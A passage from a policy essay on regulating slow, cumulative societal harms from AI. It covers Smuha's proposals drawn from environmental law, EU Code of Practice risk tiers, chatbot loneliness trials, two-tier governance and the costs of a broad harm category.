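Smuha looks to environmental law because it addresses a similar problem. A woman who lives downstream of several factories may not be able to prove which of them polluted her water, and she may not be ill yet. European environmental law therefore does not rely only on lawsuits by injured people, and Smuha would adapt three of its methods to AI.

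One legal change would be to require public authorities to assess how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law before they design or buy it to help with their decisions. They would publish the assessment and invite comments. Once the system was running, they would evaluate it regularly and let independent auditors examine it.

Another proposal is to have a public agency monitor AI's effects on society, much as the European Environment Agency monitors pollution. Individuals and small campaign groups rarely have the expertise to do this. Smuha admits that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but it can be broken into more concrete parts, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index.

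The last is a set of rights that anyone could use without having suffered harm. People could request information about a public AI system without giving a reason and comment on plans to introduce one. They could also go to court if the authority had skipped the assessment, ignored the right to comment or broken the rules on AI.

Robodebt shows what these rights might achieve. Under Smuha's rules, officials would have had to publish an assessment before the launch. A retired accountant who had never claimed benefits could then have asked a court in 2015, four years before the government conceded, to rule on income averaging. Officials might have written a reassuring assessment, and the accountant might have lost. But the court would have considered the whole scheme, whereas the government could end an individual's appeal by cancelling one debt.

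These remedies would work less well for the companion. Smuha would extend public participation to some private services that have in effect become part of the public sphere, but it's debatable whether millions of private conversations count. The right to sue also depends on someone having broken a rule, and a ministry might gradually lose its expertise without ever breaking one. Regular evaluation would be more likely than a lawsuit to detect that loss.

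### What a company could promise

Companies that sign the Code must write a framework setting out which risks they will accept. For each of the four compulsory risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, though the tiers may also include other measures. For other risks, they may use different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable. A company could therefore set a limit for slow harms, which depend on how people respond to a model as well as on its capabilities. In 2025 the Code's chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the duties covered, so these companies could set such a limit without a new law.

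Suppose a company promised not to release a new version of its chatbot if a four-week trial showed that it made people lonelier than the previous version did by more than 0.05 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warmer and colder chatbots had 2,028 participants and a margin of error of about 0.06 on social health. A trial of that size could not reliably distinguish a version that exceeded the limit from one that had no effect. Four times as many participants would roughly halve the margin of error.

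Small changes could also add up. If ten successive versions each increased loneliness by 0.03, each would meet the limit, but together they would increase it by 0.30, three times the difference Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks. The company would therefore have to compare each version with a fixed starting point, and preferably also with no chatbot.

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have already helped study how chatbots affect their users, in the analysis of Claude conversations and the month-long trial of ChatGPT and loneliness. Such studies can find a problem, but they don't oblige anyone to respond. A limit in a framework has more force, because the Code's signatories commit to using their own criteria to decide whether to proceed with a model.

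If the Code's drafters made slow erosion a fifth compulsory risk, every signatory would have to set a limit for it. But the present wording requires companies to define the tiers for compulsory risks by a model's capabilities. They could add a measure such as loneliness, but they would not have to, and they could not use it alone. Unless the drafters changed that rule, some companies might measure only how persuasive or charming a model can be, and not what happened to their users' friendships.

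### Who would keep watch

Kasirzadeh proposes a two-tier governance system. Central bodies would oversee the development of advanced AI through international monitoring, strict rules for developers and emergency plans, somewhat as governments try to control nuclear weapons. A network of sector bodies would watch for harms that accumulate, as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

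For example, a school inspectorate might notice that pupils' essays were getting worse when they wrote without AI, while a court service in the same region saw appeal judges sending back more rulings. Each might consider its own problem minor. If they compared their data, they might find that both problems had grown fastest where people relied most on AI. But Kasirzadeh gives the central tier the job of overseeing advanced AI, so someone would still have to combine the findings from different sectors.

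Much of the necessary information exists or would be fairly easy to collect, but many different organisations hold it.

| What may be eroding | What to track | Who would hold the data | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' skill | Share of old cases they decide correctly without AI | Government agencies | Staff turnover |
| Accountability | Successful appeals, grouped by reason | Courts and tribunals | New laws |
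| Access to work | Qualified applicants whom every employer rejects | Employers and software suppliers | A recession |
| Judgement of news | Ability to tell new real stories from false ones | Survey researchers | A change in news habits |
| Ties between people | Time spent with others, and how many people someone could ask for help | Statistical offices | Remote work |
| Bargaining power | Share of government revenue that comes from wages | Finance ministries | Tax reform |

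Some of these measures need cooperation from companies that have little reason to offer it. A single employer can't tell whether an applicant has been rejected everywhere else. The supplier of a shared screening program might be able to, but publishing the number of applicants rejected everywhere could embarrass its customers.

Chatbot companies hold the best records of how people use their products. The Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models, which helps evaluators test what a model can do. To study slow effects, researchers would also need to follow the same users for years, which Sharma and colleagues could not do. Usage records are extremely private, but volunteers could let researchers combine theirs with yearly interviews. People who depend heavily on a chatbot might be the least willing to take part.

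Even with good data, it would be hard to tell how much of a change AI caused. Suppose a monitoring agency finds that adults spend 60 minutes a week less with friends than they did five years ago. A quarter of adults use a companion chatbot, and their weekly time with friends has fallen by 90 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for everyone else. If the users would otherwise have changed as much as the non-users, the chatbot reduced their time with friends by an average of 40 minutes a week. Averaged over all adults, this accounts for 10 of the 60 minutes.

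The true figure could be lower, because people who were already withdrawing from their friends might have been more likely to start using the chatbot. It could also be higher, because non-users see less of friends who stay at home with a chatbot. If three companies offered companions and many people used two of them, dividing the blame would be even harder.

A court would need to settle these questions before ordering one company to pay damages, but a regulator might not need to settle them before requiring further research. The regulator could, for instance, make companies launch new companions in some regions a year before others, so that researchers could compare the regions. A legal category for slow harms would be especially useful if it let regulators investigate this early.

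### The costs of a broad category

A government could use a vague category to control speech, and Kommerskollegium's own examples show how easily this might happen. It worries that ranking software could favour content claiming that EU digital rules suppress innovation over analyses of the rules' benefits, and that stories of European economic decline could discourage investors and change how people vote. Both claims are ordinary political opinions, and an authority that treated their popularity as a harm would be protecting its own policies from criticism.

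Kommerskollegium answers that the danger comes from a one-sided stream of information, not from any one article, and that regulators should deal with specific mechanisms. The distinction is workable if the rules ignore what people say. A regulator could examine what happens when a platform stops ranking posts by the attention they attract, whatever the posts are about. But the distinction would fail if the regulator counted increased trust in government as success. A safer measure would be whether people could tell true claims from false ones, including claims that embarrassed the government.

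The category could also blur responsibility. If thousands of decisions together weaken an institution, everyone involved can blame the others. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* warns of the opposite problem, that focusing on individual responsibility hides failures of the whole system. It compares this to climate change, where public attention turned to personal lifestyle choices that made little difference. Smuha's approach partly avoids both problems because it gives a particular authority the duty to assess its system. The authority can fail in that duty even if nobody can prove what caused a wider decline, and a family wrongly refused housing can still bring its own complaint.

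Some companies would object that assessing these broad effects would slow innovation. Kommerskollegium replies that medicines, food additives and financial products undergo risk assessment before sale, and that this has not prevented innovation in those industries. The comparison works better for harms that appear quickly. A drug trial can measure a patient's blood pressure after six months, but no trial before launch could show how an AI companion affects friendships over ten years. The ongoing safety duties in these industries would be more relevant to such slow harms.

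The most immediate drawback is probably the extra staff time. The Code's chairs wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. If 15 providers each assessed one model for the four compulsory risks, the unit would have 60 assessments to check. Adding ten societal risks would raise this to 210, and the new assessments would involve weaker evidence and less familiar methods. The unit might then do a worse job of checking for cyberattacks or loss of control.

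Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the Code's first draft, made almost the reverse complaint, that the draft's chosen categories would absorb so much effort that systemic risks with better recent evidence would get too little. The strength of that argument depends on the harm. Kommerskollegium says the evidence for collective risks is stronger than people often acknowledge, and cites large field experiments, including one on political mobilisation with 61 million people. That experiment is evidence that online messages can influence behaviour on a large scale, but encouraging people to vote is hardly an example of erosion. Kommerskollegium also notes that researchers still disagree about how much filter bubbles, in which people mostly see views they already hold, affect society.

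Defenders of a separate category could limit its cost by starting with a few harms for which a baseline is still available, such as the unaided skill of officials in offices that have not yet adopted AI. The monitoring body could publish in advance how large a change would justify further action, and stop tracking any measure that showed no change after ten years.
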